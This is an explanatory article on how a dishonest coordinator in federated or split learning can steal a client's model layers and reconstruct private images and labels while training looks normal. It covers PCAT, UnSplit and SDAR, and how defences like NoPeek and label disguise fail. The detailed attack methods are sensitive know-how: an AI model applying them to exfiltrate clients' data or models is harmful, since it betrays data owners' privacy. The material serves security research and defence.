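# Malicious coordinators in federated and split learning: attacks that keep training running, and defences

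## How coordinated training works and what a dishonest coordinator controls

Federated learning and split learning are two ways to train one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. These owners, called *clients*, might be phones holding typed messages or hospitals holding scans. In both methods, the clients exchange numbers with a central *coordinator*, the server or platform that sends out the model, collects the clients' messages and combines them. These numbers depend on the data, so a dishonest coordinator may be able to use them to learn about it.

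McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* and acknowledged that "some trust of the server coordinating the training is still required". How much trust is required remains an open question. The hard case is a malicious coordinator under which training still looks normal and produces an accurate model. Clients then see no failure and have no obvious reason to leave.

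*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) separates "cross-silo" training, among roughly 2 to 100 organisations, from "cross-device" training on phones, which Google uses for its Gboard keyboard. A cross-device system typically draws on a million to ten billion devices, picks 50 to 5,000 of them for each round, and needs 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days.

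### One round of federated learning

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training measures the network's error with a *loss*, computes the *gradient* (how the loss changes as each weight changes), and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. In federated learning, the clients compute the gradients.

The coordinator picks some clients and sends each of them the current weights $w_t$. Client $k$ holds $n_k$ records. It computes $g_k = \nabla F_k(w_t)$, the gradient of its average loss $F_k$ over its own records, and returns it. The coordinator then takes one step with the weighted average:

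$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

Here $n$ is the number of records held by all the selected clients together and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. This is FedSGD, short for federated stochastic gradient descent. It spends a whole round of communication on a single step, which is expensive over phone connections. In FedAvg (federated averaging) each client instead repeats the step $w^k \leftarrow w^k - \eta \nabla F_k(w^k)$ several times, usually on small batches of its data, and sends back the weights it ends up with. The coordinator averages those:

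$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}$$

McMahan and colleagues found that FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds. The gradient or change in weights that a client returns is its *update*.

As a small example, three clinics want to predict how many days a patient will stay. Their model has a single weight $w$, which is its prediction for every patient. The loss is half the squared error, so a clinic's gradient is $w$ minus that clinic's average stay. Training starts at $w = 0$ with a learning rate of $\eta = 0.5$.

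| Clinic | Records | Average stay | Gradient at $w = 0$ | Weight after two local steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | −2 | 1.5 |
| B | 30 | 4 | −4 | 3 |
| C | 60 | 7 | −7 | 5.25 |
| Weighted average | | 5.6 | −5.6 | 4.2 |

The best weight for this model is 5.6, the average over all hundred patients. One round of FedSGD moves the weight from 0 to 2.8, while one round of FedAvg with two local steps moves it from 0 to 4.2, which is closer to the best value.

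The coordinator has seen no patient record, but it sent 0 and clinic A returned −2, so it knows that A's average stay is 2 days. If A had only one patient, that would be the patient's stay. Recovering data from a real network's updates is harder, though not always by much. McMahan and colleagues note that for a simple model that only counts words, the non-zero entries of a gradient can show exactly which words a user typed. *Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) explains that large batches and repeated local steps make recovery harder because they mix the contributions of many records. Much of what a malicious coordinator does is an attempt to separate those contributions again.

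### One step of split learning

In split learning, the client runs the network's first layers, up to a chosen "cut layer", and the coordinator runs the rest. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) proposed versions of this setup for hospitals that cannot share scans or test results. In the notation of *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025), the client feeds a record $x$ through its layers and sends the coordinator the resulting *intermediate activations*, $z = f_c(x)$, which many papers call "smashed data". The coordinator finishes the prediction, $\hat{y} = f_s(z)$, compares it with the true label $y$ to get the loss $L$, and updates its own layers. It sends back only the gradient at the cut, $\partial L / \partial z$, which the client carries back through its own layers to update them.

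The coordinator needs the labels to compute the loss, so in the basic form the client sends those too. In a "U-shaped" variant, the client runs the last few layers itself and keeps the labels. Split learning is attractive because it requires little computation from clients. Vepakomma and colleagues report that, with 100 clients training an image classifier, each client needed about 0.15 teraflops of computation, against 29.4 for federated learning.

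Suppose clinic A has a patient with a severity score of 4 who stayed 2 days. A's layer multiplies by 1 and sends 4. The coordinator's layer multiplies by 0.25 and predicts 1 day, an error of −1. The gradient at the cut is that error times the coordinator's weight, −0.25, and this is all that A receives. With a learning rate of 0.05, A's weight rises to 1.05 and the coordinator's to 0.45, and the prediction for the same patient becomes 1.89. Clinic B then copies A's layer and takes its turn, and C follows. (Passing the client layers round in this way is the usual multi-client arrangement, according to Gao and Zhang (2023), in *PCAT*.)

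Clinic A cannot check whether the −0.25 it received is the correct gradient. It knows the label but not the coordinator's weight, so +0.25 would have looked just as plausible. Shabbir and colleagues list the lack of robust ways to verify the training process as one of split learning's main limitations.

### What the coordinator controls

| | Federated learning | Split learning |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | The task, the architecture and the first weights of the whole model | Its own layers; the client may keep its layers secret |
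| Messages to clients | A full set of weights each round | The gradient at the cut; in the U-shaped form, also the output of the middle layers |
| Selection | Which clients join each round | Little to choose with one client; with several, they train in turn |
| Registration | Who enters the pool of clients | Matters only with several clients |
| Combining rule | The average, its weighting and the step size | No average in the basic form; it computes the loss and updates its own layers |
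| Private computation | Anything it can do with past updates and outside data | The same with activations, any labels it receives, and every past version of its own layers |

The federated column lists more powers. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021), in *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, point out that a coordinator that chose the task already knows what kind of data the clients hold, and that one that samples the clients can target a particular person. Xie, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning*, conclude that an attacker can target every component of a federated system, though they consider dishonest clients as often as dishonest servers.

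No client observes the coordinator's private computation. It often relies on *auxiliary data*, which resembles the clients' own data and which the coordinator uses to prepare an attack. Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, describe the assumption that the coordinator holds such data as widely accepted. The amount can be small: Boenisch and colleagues assume about one batch, and Gao and Zhang assume between 0.1% and 5% of the size of the private training set.

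Clients, by contrast, control very little. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023) trace the attacks to this imbalance of power in a follow-up paper, *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy*. Clients cannot communicate directly with one another, because every message passes through the coordinator. The software on the phone is usually proprietary and often comes from the same company that runs the server. A phone also receives the model only occasionally. Avent and colleagues expect a typical device to take part in a training task just once, which would leave it with no other snapshot of the model for comparison.

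### Why the coordinator wants training to succeed

A coordinator could attack crudely, wrecking the model to extract as much data as possible. Usually it has two reasons not to.

A dishonest coordinator can have a financial reason to want a working model. Gao and Zhang describe a company with computing power that trains a model with a client company that owns data, and the two share the revenue. If the computing company can imitate the client's half of the network, it can run the service alone and keep all the revenue, but only if the network works. They contrast this with feature-space hijacking, an earlier attack in which the coordinator trains the client's layers for a purpose of its own. That attack exposes private inputs but ruins the network, leaving no working client half to steal.

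A failed run also exposes the attacker. Gao and Zhang note that the hijacking attack leaves no usable model because the coordinator has replaced the learning task with another, and that clients can detect the attack for the same reason. Liu (2023) argues in *Federated learning with differential privacy and an untrusted aggregator* that a well-known company is unlikely to misbehave for long, because it has a lot to lose if it is caught and the press and users watch it closely, but that a rogue employee might take over for a while. Boenisch and colleagues add that at large software firms two or three colluding employees may be enough to approve a code change.

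Both lines of thought lead to the *occasionally malicious* coordinator, which attacks in a few rounds and behaves properly in the others. Boenisch and colleagues introduced the term in their 2023 paper, and Liu uses the near-equivalent "occasionally byzantine" (in computer science, a byzantine participant is one that may do anything at all). If five of 500 training rounds are hostile, the honest 99% can still produce a good model. Wang and Li point out that training on a doctored model contributes little to the shared one. This is a real drawback for an attacker that strikes constantly, but hardly matters to one that strikes only five times. Liu's system, Aero, is designed around this assumption of occasional attacks. It aims to guarantee privacy at all times, but accuracy only while the server and the participating devices behave properly.

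None of this restrains everyone. An outsider who breaks into the server for an afternoon may not care whether the model is any good.

### Three meanings of "following the protocol"

Papers on these attacks often state that the coordinator follows the protocol. They do not all mean the same thing by it.

The strictest meaning is *exact compliance*, which means that every message a client receives is the one an honest coordinator would have sent, and the attack consists entirely of private computation. When the coordinator sends 0, receives −2 and works out clinic A's average, it has complied exactly. So has the coordinator in PCAT, which privately trains an imitation of the client.

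In a looser meaning, *permitted operations*, the coordinator does only what the protocol allows, such as choosing clients or admitting new ones, but makes those choices to serve the attack. For example, it might invite clinic A to a round in which it controls the other two clients.

The loosest is *correct form*, where messages arrive on time and have the right shape but their content is false. For example, the coordinator announces a new weight of 3.9 when the clinics' gradients give 2.8, or returns +0.25 when the true gradient is −0.25.

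The standard vocabulary has only two terms for these three cases. *Threats to Federated Learning* (2020) defines an *honest-but-curious* adversary as one that tries to learn what it can without deviating from the protocol, and a *malicious* adversary as one that deviates at will by modifying, replaying or removing messages. Exact compliance is honest-but-curious and false content is malicious, but permitted operations don't fit clearly under either term. It is more useful to call a coordinator malicious whenever it chooses or alters what it sends, or whom it selects, in order to attack, even if no rule forbids the choice.

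Authors disagree most openly about whether a coordinator that alters the model's weights breaks the protocol. Boenisch and colleagues (2023) study a coordinator that alters the weights so that updates reveal more, and fills the round with fake clients. They say it "does not deviate from the protocol", because setting weights, selecting clients and adding users are all valid operations. Wang and Li write that a server that alters the model "disregards the federated learning protocol". Boenisch and colleagues are also inconsistent. In their conclusion they refer to malicious attackers who "do not follow protocol", and in their abstract they describe the fake clients as deviating from it, although they say the server that controls those clients does not.

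Whether a coordinator that sends doctored weights breaks the protocol seems to depend on the round. In FedAvg as McMahan and colleagues define it, the coordinator initialises the model, so hostile starting weights are arguably permitted, although a random draw is normal practice. After that, the coordinator must average what the clients return and send the same new weights to every selected client. After the clinics' first round of FedSGD, the only correct message is 2.8. A doctored model sent in the middle of training, or to only one client, is correctly formatted but has the wrong content, and in those cases Wang and Li have the stronger argument. Boenisch and colleagues are right about a practical limit, because clinic A never sees the gradients from B and C and so cannot recompute the 2.8. Whether it could notice weights that look odd is a separate question.

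### Two kinds of fake participant

Papers use similar terms for two different techniques. One is the *pseudo-client*, a model that the coordinator trains privately to behave like a client. It never registers, sends messages or joins a round. PCAT uses a pseudo-client, and its coordinator follows the protocol exactly throughout.

A *sybil client* is a fake participant that the coordinator registers as if it were real. It takes a place in the round and returns whatever the coordinator chooses. Sybil clients matter most under secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the coordinator only the sum of the clients' updates. If all but one of those updates come from sybil clients, the coordinator can subtract them from the sum to recover the real client's update. Adding sybil clients to a deployed system is feasible. Boenisch and colleagues cite Google researchers who, for a research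 project, put 189 of them into the live training of the Gboard keyboard alongside real users.

A better identity check at registration might keep sybils out, but it would not stop pseudo-clients, because they exist only on the coordinator's machines.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit, reached by adding random noise, on how much one record or one person can change the output of a computation. A randomised procedure $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one entry and any set $R$ of possible outputs,

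$$P[A(D) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[A(D') \in R] + \delta.$$

Small values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean strong protection, because the output would have been almost as likely without that entry.

Liu gives the usual advice for federated learning, which is to keep $\varepsilon$ near or below 1 and $\delta$ below one divided by the number of devices. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is the official guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, on judging differential privacy claims. If the coordinator is dishonest, the protection depends heavily on who adds the noise. In the arrangement with the least overhead and the highest accuracy, the coordinator adds it after seeing every client's update.

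## A fake client trained beside the real one

The pseudo-client attack (PCAT) lets a split-learning coordinator build a substitute for the client's first layers, the only part of the network it lacks, without changing any messages. Gao and Zhang designed it for a coordinator that has a few labelled examples of the task but does not know the number or type of layers the client runs.

The coordinator's own layers never receive a private record, but they learn to turn the client's activations into correct answers. To exploit this, the coordinator can attach new first layers of its own, feed in its few examples, and adjust the new layers until the answers are correct. This pushes the new layers towards producing activations like the client's.

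### One training step

As before, $f_c$ denotes the client's layers and $f_s$ the coordinator's; $\tilde f_c$ denotes the pseudo-client. One training step under attack runs as follows.

1. The step begins as usual: the client sends activations $z$ and labels $y$ for a batch, and the coordinator computes the loss $L(f_s(z), y)$ and its gradients.
2. In private, the coordinator picks some of its own examples $\tilde x$ that have the same labels $y$. It runs them through the pseudo-client and then through $f_s$, computes a second loss, and uses that loss to update the pseudo-client only.
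3. The coordinator returns the correct gradient at the cut, $\partial L/\partial z$, to the client and updates $f_s$ using the first loss only.

With $\theta_s$ for the weights of $f_s$ and $\phi$ for those of the pseudo-client, the two updates are

$$\theta_s \leftarrow \theta_s - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_s} L\big(f_s(z),\, y\big), \qquad \phi \leftarrow \phi - \eta\,\nabla_{\phi} L\big(f_s(\tilde f_c(\tilde x)),\, y\big).$$

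The pseudo-client's weights $\phi$ appear neither in the first update nor in the gradient that the client receives. With the same starting weights and batches, runs with and without the attack therefore produce identical messages, so the client cannot detect the attack by inspecting what it receives. Timing need not reveal the attack either, because the coordinator could save each version of $f_s$ and train the pseudo-client long after training with the real client has ended.

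The clinic example shows why the pseudo-client ends up close to the real client. If clinic A trains repeatedly on its earlier patient (severity 4, a stay of 2 days), its weight settles at about 1.06 and the coordinator's at about 0.47, so the predicted stay is 4 × 1.06 × 0.47, or about 2 days. Suppose the coordinator has its own patient, with a severity of 2 and a stay of 1 day. It attaches a pseudo-client with a single weight $v$ and adjusts $v$ until 2 × $v$ × 0.47 = 1. This gives $v$ ≈ 1.06, which is clinic A's private weight.

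Adding clients does not hinder the attack, because they take turns training the same layers and the coordinator still has only one evolving client model to imitate.

### Why the timing matters

Unlike the clinic example, which has only one solution, a real network has a great many, because very different pseudo-clients can all be correct on a few examples. Most of them fail on new examples. Gao and Zhang found that the coordinator does much better if it trains the pseudo-client during the real training instead of afterwards.

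The test used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The real client and the coordinator trained LeNet-5, a small image network, on 60,000 images and reached 99.18% accuracy. The coordinator had ten images of its own, one of each digit. When it trained a whole network on those ten alone, it reached 51.33%. When it waited for the real training to finish, froze its own layers and trained a pseudo-client against them, it reached 83.05%. When it trained the pseudo-client step by step alongside the real client, it reached 90.7%.

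According to Gao and Zhang, the changing versions of $f_s$ guide the pseudo-client towards a solution like the real client's, because at every step both have to work with the same coordinator layers and so develop together. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* that a pseudo-client trained only against the finished layers can settle on a solution whose internal features do not match the client's. The measurements fit this explanation. The pseudo-client trained during the run produced activations very close to the real client's, while those of an independently trained network were far off.

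The effect also appears without any split. In a preliminary experiment, Gao and Zhang used 100 images to train a small copy of a complete network. The copy reached 73.52% on its own, 82.06% when it imitated the finished network's outputs, and 88.44% when it imitated the network's outputs throughout training. The original scored 98.82%.

Two refinements raise the accuracy further. The first, *label alignment*, is the matching of labels in step 2. If the client has just sent a batch of threes and eights, the coordinator trains the pseudo-client on its own threes and eights, so the two sets of gradients point in similar directions. On MNIST, with 25 samples per class, alignment cut the accuracy gap between the stolen model and the real one from 1.95 to 1.09 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, it cut the gap from 9.06 to 6.01 points with 100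 samples per class.

The second is a *late start*, which skips the first batches, when the coordinator's layers are still close to random and can send the pseudo-client's training in the wrong direction. This raised accuracy on MNIST from 89.57% to 91.05% with one sample per class. Waiting too long loses some of the guidance, but even a badly timed start did better than stealing after training.

### How much of the function the coordinator gets

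The main experiments used three image tasks of increasing difficulty, including Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of photographs. The client ran the first two layers, where Gao and Zhang count a block of several operations as one layer.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | LeNet-5 | VGG16 | MobileNet |
| Client's samples per class | 5,400 | 4,500 | 450 |
| Coordinator's samples per class | 5 | 250 | 10 |
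| Coordinator trains alone | 63.38% | 74.16% | 13.62% |
| Pseudo-client trained afterwards | 91.67% | 85.62% | 69.8% |
| Pseudo-client trained during the run | 96.89% | 89.48% | 73.46% |
| Real client and coordinator | 99% | 93.2% | about 80% |

The coordinator has far less data than the client, about 0.1% as much for MNIST, 2% for Tiny ImageNet and 5% to 6% for CIFAR-10. The gain is largest on Tiny ImageNet, where 2,000 images are far too few to train a network from scratch. It is smaller on CIFAR-10, because a coordinator with 2,500 images can already do fairly well alone.

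These figures are less surprising given that the coordinator already had most of the model. It had trained every layer after the second on the client's full dataset, and it needed its own examples only to rebuild the first two layers. Stealing those layers still harms the client, because they were the only thing that made it necessary to the finished service.

With fewer samples, the results varied by task. One image per class gave 90.77% on MNIST but 45.40% on Tiny ImageNet, where 25 per class raised the result to 77.11%. On CIFAR-10, ten per class gave only 49.03%.

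The coordinator also has to guess an architecture for the pseudo-client. On MNIST, a pseudo-client with the same structure as the real one reached 97.17% and a more complex one 97.13%, but a simpler one reached only 73.60%. The simpler one lost much less on CIFAR-10, where it reached 87.54%, against 88.90% for the same structure. A coordinator that doesn't know the client's architecture can therefore choose a more complex pseudo-client and lose very little.

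### Recovering inputs and labels

A working pseudo-client also helps the coordinator reconstruct private records. The coordinator knows both the inputs and the activations for its own examples, so it can train a reverse network that turns the pseudo-client's activations back into images. It then feeds this network the activations it saved from the real client during training. The reconstructions are coarse because the reverse network was trained on so few examples.

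The coordinator refines each one by adjusting the image itself. It holds the pseudo-client fixed and searches for the input $\hat x$ whose activations best match the real ones:

$$\hat x = \arg\min_{x'} \big\| \tilde f_c(x') - z \big\|^2,$$

starting from the coarse image. In Gao and Zhang's tests this recovered recognisable images from all three datasets, including images of classes that the coordinator had no examples of. One coordinator without a single picture of a 3 could still reconstruct the client's threes.

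To reconstruct inputs, the pseudo-client has to match the real client's activations in detail, whereas stealing the client's function only requires activations that $f_s$ classifies correctly. Liu and colleagues report a similar criticism from work on a later attack, MAERA: training on the task alone leaves a gap between the two feature spaces, and the reconstructed images lose detail. Other successors, such as SDAR and FORA (from *A Stealthy Wrongdoer*, 2024), train the pseudo-client to match the real client's activations directly. PCAT's reconstruction also assumes that the client's layers are invertible, and Gao and Zhang leave open what to do when they are not.

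In U-shaped split learning, the coordinator also needs a *pseudo-top model* $\tilde f_t$ to imitate the client's last layers. It passes its own labelled examples through the pseudo-client, its middle layers and the pseudo-top model, and uses the loss to train both imitations. It still updates the middle layers using only the gradients that the real client sends back. To infer a private label, the coordinator runs the client's real activations through the middle layers and the pseudo-top model, which outputs the predicted label.

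With 25 samples per class on MNIST, this recovered 98.23% of the labels. On CIFAR-10 it recovered 93.23% with 250 samples per class and 89.10% with 25, but only 19.29% with 10. Because the coordinator does not see the labels here, it cannot align them, and stealing the model's function becomes harder when data are scarce. With one sample per class on MNIST, the stolen model reached 72.30%, compared with 90.77% in the basic form of the attack. With 25 per class, the gap was much smaller, at 96.98% against 97.91%.

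### What the coordinator needs to have already

In most of these experiments, the coordinator's examples were a subset of the client's private training set. This is convenient for a benchmark but an odd threat model, because the coordinator already has some of the data that split learning was meant to protect. A more realistic attacker would collect its own examples from public sources.

Gao and Zhang did run some tests with separate data. On MNIST, ten samples per class from outside the private set gave 98.01%, no worse than the 97.91% from 25 samples inside it. On CIFAR-10, with only one client layer, 20 outside samples per class gave 82.77%, about ten points below the real model. It is hard to tell how much of that gap comes from using separate data, because the results with overlapping data are inconsistent. One experiment gave 91.10% from 50 samples per class, and another gave 86.50%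 from 100, again with one client layer.

Even the separate samples came from the same benchmark, so they closely resembled the private images. In another test on CIFAR-10, the coordinator used photographs with the same class names from a different collection, ImageNet. Accuracy fell as the coordinator's data became less like the client's. It was highest with private samples, followed by outside samples from CIFAR-10, then an even mixture of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and was lowest with ImageNet alone.

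A pseudo-client can learn to recognise classes missing from the coordinator's own data. When the coordinator had no images of the digit 3, the pseudo-client trained during the run recognised 94.95% of threes, while a network that the coordinator trained alone recognised none. When the coordinator had no deer images from CIFAR-10, the pseudo-client recognised 70.2% of deer, compared with 95.2% for the real model. The coordinator's layers had trained on activations from many deer images, and a pseudo-client that has learned the general mapping from the other nine classes can partly use what those layers learned.

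The number of layers the client runs has a clearer effect. On Tiny ImageNet, the stolen model's accuracy fell from 79.01% with one client layer to 78.23% with two, 75.33% with three and 68.63% with four. A client can therefore weaken the attack by running more of the network, but this takes more computing power, which split learning is meant to save.

All of this evidence comes from image classifiers. Liu and colleagues' survey of split learning for large language models lists PCAT among the attacks designed for conventional networks, whose ideas might in principle carry over. More would be at stake with a language model, because it trains by predicting the next word-piece in a text, which makes its labels the private text itself, shifted by one position. In the basic form of split learning, the client would send its text directly to the coordinator. In the U-shaped form, an attack that infers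 the labels would recover the text.

### UnSplit: no data, but a known architecture

*UnSplit* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2021), a predecessor of PCAT, needs no examples. It assumes instead that the coordinator knows the architecture of the client's layers, which is plausible when, for example, a researcher designs the whole network and hospitals supply the data. Like PCAT, UnSplit involves only computation that the coordinator does in private, so the client cannot detect it.

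The coordinator starts with a random copy of the client's layers, $\tilde f_c$ with weights $\tilde\theta$, and a random guess $\tilde x$ at the input. It has one piece of evidence, the activations $z$, and searches for an input and a set of weights that would together produce them:

$$\tilde x^* = \arg\min_{\tilde x}\; \mathrm{MSE}\big(\tilde f_c(\tilde\theta, \tilde x),\, z\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(\tilde x), \qquad \tilde\theta^* = \arg\min_{\tilde\theta}\; \mathrm{MSE}\big(\tilde f_c(\tilde\theta, \tilde x),\, z\big).$$

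MSE is the mean squared error, and TV (total variation) measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, so the extra term favours smooth images. Changing the input and the weights at the same time worked poorly, so the coordinator alternates between improving the input for a while with the weights fixed and improving the weights with the input fixed. Erdoğan and colleagues needed one to five minutes per image on a personal computer.

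The search works less well when the client runs more layers, because many combinations of input and weights produce the same activations. On MNIST, the copied client reached 97.45% accuracy when the real client ran one layer, close to the original's 98%, but 63.3% with six. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, accuracy fell from 86.11% to 16.12%.

UnSplit infers labels from the gradients that the client sends back in U-shaped split learning. The coordinator tries each possible label on a copy of the client's last layer with random weights, then picks the label whose gradient is closest to the one the client sent. This works perfectly if the client's final part is a single layer.

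Gao and Zhang compared the two attacks. For stealing the model's function, they gave PCAT 5 samples per class on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10. For stealing the labels, they gave it 5 on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10.

| | UnSplit | PCAT |
|---|---|---|
| What the coordinator must have | The client's architecture | A few labelled examples |
| MNIST, one client layer | 93.75% (real model 98%) | 98.75% (real model 99%) |
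| MNIST, two client layers | 63.3% | 96.79% |
| CIFAR-10, one client layer | 43.69% (real model 71%) | 91.10% (real model 93.2%) |
| CIFAR-10, two client layers | 22.12% | 78.57% |
| MNIST labels, one final layer | 100% | 98.82% |
| MNIST labels, two final layers | 9.1% | 96.58% |
| CIFAR-10 labels, one final layer | 100% | 93.42% |
| CIFAR-10 labels, two final layers | 8.1% | 92.57% |

Gao and Zhang's MNIST figures for UnSplit with "one" and "two" layers are identical to those Erdoğan and colleagues report for three and six. This is probably because Gao and Zhang count a convolution, the function applied to its output and the pooling step after it as one layer, while Erdoğan and colleagues count them separately. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies of the real models show that the two attacks faced different networks, so the raw percentages are not comparable. PCAT still did better after allowing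 for both differences. On CIFAR-10, its stolen model was 2 points less accurate than the real one with one client layer and 15 points less accurate with two, while UnSplit's was 27 and 49 points less accurate.

Going by Gao and Zhang's formulas and figures for MNIST, PCAT also needs only about a ninth of UnSplit's computation to steal the function, because it trains on the coordinator's 50 images, while UnSplit has to work through the client's 54,000. A coordinator with no examples of the task still has to use UnSplit, which may be enough against a very shallow client.

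### Why protecting the activations does not protect the function

Most defences for split learning try to make the activations less revealing. NoPeek, the best known, adds a penalty to the training loss. The penalty is the distance correlation between the private inputs and the activations, a measure of how strongly the two depend on each other:

$$L_{\text{total}} = \alpha \cdot \mathrm{DCOR}(x, z) + (1-\alpha) \cdot L_{\text{task}}.$$

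NoPeek does very little to prevent theft of function. On MNIST, Gao and Zhang found that the stolen model's accuracy stayed within 0.99 to 3.57 points of the real model's at every strength of the defence they tried. They quote this range as their overall result, but on CIFAR-10 the gap was 7 to 14 points. Little of that gap can be attributed to NoPeek, since it was already 10 points with no defence. At the strongest CIFAR-10 setting, NoPeek reduced the real model's accuracy from 93.2% to 62.61%, and the stolen model still reached 55.13%. Erdoğan and colleagues had already found that on MNIST, the client copied by UnSplit performed as well as the original even with the penalty in place.

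Adding random noise to the activations even helped the attacker. On Tiny ImageNet, the strongest noise Gao and Zhang tried left the real model's accuracy almost unchanged at 80.07% but raised the stolen model's from 74.52% to 79.45%. The noise did protect the inputs, making reconstructed images about ten times less accurate. Gao and Zhang think noise slows the real model's training and lets the pseudo-client catch up. Another possible reason is that layers trained on noisy activations learn to tolerate inexact ones, such as the pseudo-client's.

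Adding noise to the gradients did not help either. The client can add noise to each gradient it receives before updating its own layers, as in differential privacy. On MNIST, the strongest noise setting lowered the real model's accuracy from 99% to 84.71% and the stolen model's to 80.84%.

These failures all occur because the pseudo-client trains on the coordinator's examples and layers rather than on the client's activations. The activations matter only because the coordinator's layers learned from them. If a defence leaves enough information in the activations for those layers to learn the task, the pseudo-client can still learn from the layers, but removing that information makes the shared model useless.

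The same reasoning applies to the defence in *LightSplit* (Cihangiroglu, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2026), which was not tested against PCAT. The client compresses its activations with a fixed random projection, which multiplies them by a matrix to produce far fewer numbers. This discards detail that an attacker would need to rebuild an image and cuts the effectiveness of reconstruction attacks by up to a factor of seven. But the projection is designed to preserve the distances between classes so that the coordinator's layers can still classify. A pseudo-client could learn to produce the compressed activations instead of the full ones.

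### Defences aimed at the theft itself

A more promising approach is to interfere with what the coordinator's layers learn. In *Functionality and Data Stealing by Pseudo-Client Attack and Target Defenses*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) looked for defences against PCAT and then improved the attack to get past them.

One such defence is for the client to disguise its labels. Suppose the client uses a secret code, sending "7" as the label for every 3 and swapping the other digits' labels in the same way. The coordinator's layers learn to output 7 when they receive the activations of a 3. Unaware of this, the coordinator trains the pseudo-client on its own picture of a 3 until the output is 3, which pushes the activations towards those of some other digit. Liu and colleagues report that the original PCAT fails under such a defence. The defence also seems easy to use, since the client can keep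 the code and translate the model's answers back.

Improved PCAT, as Liu and colleagues describe it, stops relying on the disguised labels. The coordinator replaces the last layer, which has learned the wrong labels, with a pseudo-top model. It keeps the middle layers, which have still learned to tell the digits apart despite the wrong labels. It also trains several models in parallel and keeps the one that matches best. With these changes, the attack again steals the real function. Disguised labels leave the coordinator in roughly the same position as in U-shaped split learning, where it sees no labels at all, and PCAT already worked there.

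Newer defences still use secret labels. *Client-cooperative split learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes CliCooper, a system that combines them with noise on the activations. It is designed for settings where one client owns the data and other clients do the training. Deng and colleagues report that models copied from it reached about 1% accuracy, no better than guessing, and that the similarity of reconstructed data to the originals fell from 0.50 to 0.03. An attack that replaces the last layer, as Improved PCAT does, would be the natural way to test how much the secret labels contribute.

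*Model Rake* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each client two sets of first layers. A secret rule assigns every record to one set or the other, and extra terms in the loss push the outputs of the two sets apart. An attacker who tries to learn a single imitation from input–output pairs then gets a blend of the two sets. For linear layers $A_1$ and $A_2$, and two groups of records with the same spread, the best single imitation is the average, $(A_1 + A_2)/2$. If the two secret weights were 1 and −3, the attacker would learn −1, which matches neither.

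In tests on a table of forest data with seven classes, the defence cut the stolen model's accuracy from 78.99% to 36.87% and the real model's by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Training took about 8% longer. An attacker who knew about the defence and trained two imitations did no better on this dataset, reaching 33.32% accuracy.

However, the coordinator in those tests submits inputs it chooses to the client's finished layers and trains a copy to reproduce the outputs. PCAT never does this, so the averaging result does not apply to it. Under *Model Rake*, the coordinator's layers must give correct answers for both kinds of activation, but a pseudo-client might need to imitate only one. The defence could therefore be much weaker against PCAT than it was in those tests.

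*Stealing Split Learning Bottom Models by Recovering Embedding Geometry* presents VENOM, a competing attack that identifies which activations lie close to one another and trains the copy to preserve those relations. VENOM outperformed standard stealing attacks on six datasets, both without defences and against several defences, including the kind that splits the client's layers into branches.

Erdoğan and colleagues concluded that provable protection requires something like homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. According to Cihangiroglu and colleagues, such cryptography requires orders of magnitude more computation, too much for the weak devices that split learning is meant to serve. Encrypting the activations alone would not be enough. The coordinator trains the pseudo-client against its own weights, so those would have to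 be unreadable to it too.

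## Other ways to learn from messages without changing them

SDAR and FORA, two successors to PCAT, reconstruct much better images because they push their imitation client's activations towards the real client's. In federated learning, the coordinator already has the whole model and works from the clients' updates instead. In all these attacks except an active version of mGAN-AI, the coordinator sends only correct messages.

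### SDAR: keeping the imitation close to the client

Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, started from a simple attack that closely resembles PCAT. The coordinator trains a pseudo-client (the *simulator*) and a reverse network (the *decoder*).

This failed on ResNet-20, a standard 20-layer image network, when the client ran the first 15 layers. The simulator learned the task, and the decoder rebuilt the coordinator's own images well. However, the decoder produced blurred images from the real client's activations, because the simulator had fitted the coordinator's images too closely and produced different activations from the client's.

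SDAR adds two *discriminators*, networks that learn to tell real examples from imitations. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator makes fake samples, a discriminator learns to spot them, and each improves by training against the other. In SDAR, the discriminator $d_1$ compares the simulator's activations with those the real client sends. The discriminator $d_2$ compares images decoded from the client's activations with the coordinator's own images. Each outputs the probability that its input is real. With $r$ for the decoder and the rest of the notation as before, the simulator and the decoder minimise

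$$L_{\text{sim}} = L\big(f_s(\tilde f_c(\tilde x)),\, \tilde y\big) - \lambda_1 \log d_1\big(\tilde f_c(\tilde x)\big), \qquad L_{\text{dec}} = \big\| r(\tilde f_c(\tilde x)) - \tilde x \big\|^2 - \lambda_2 \log d_2\big(r(z)\big).$$

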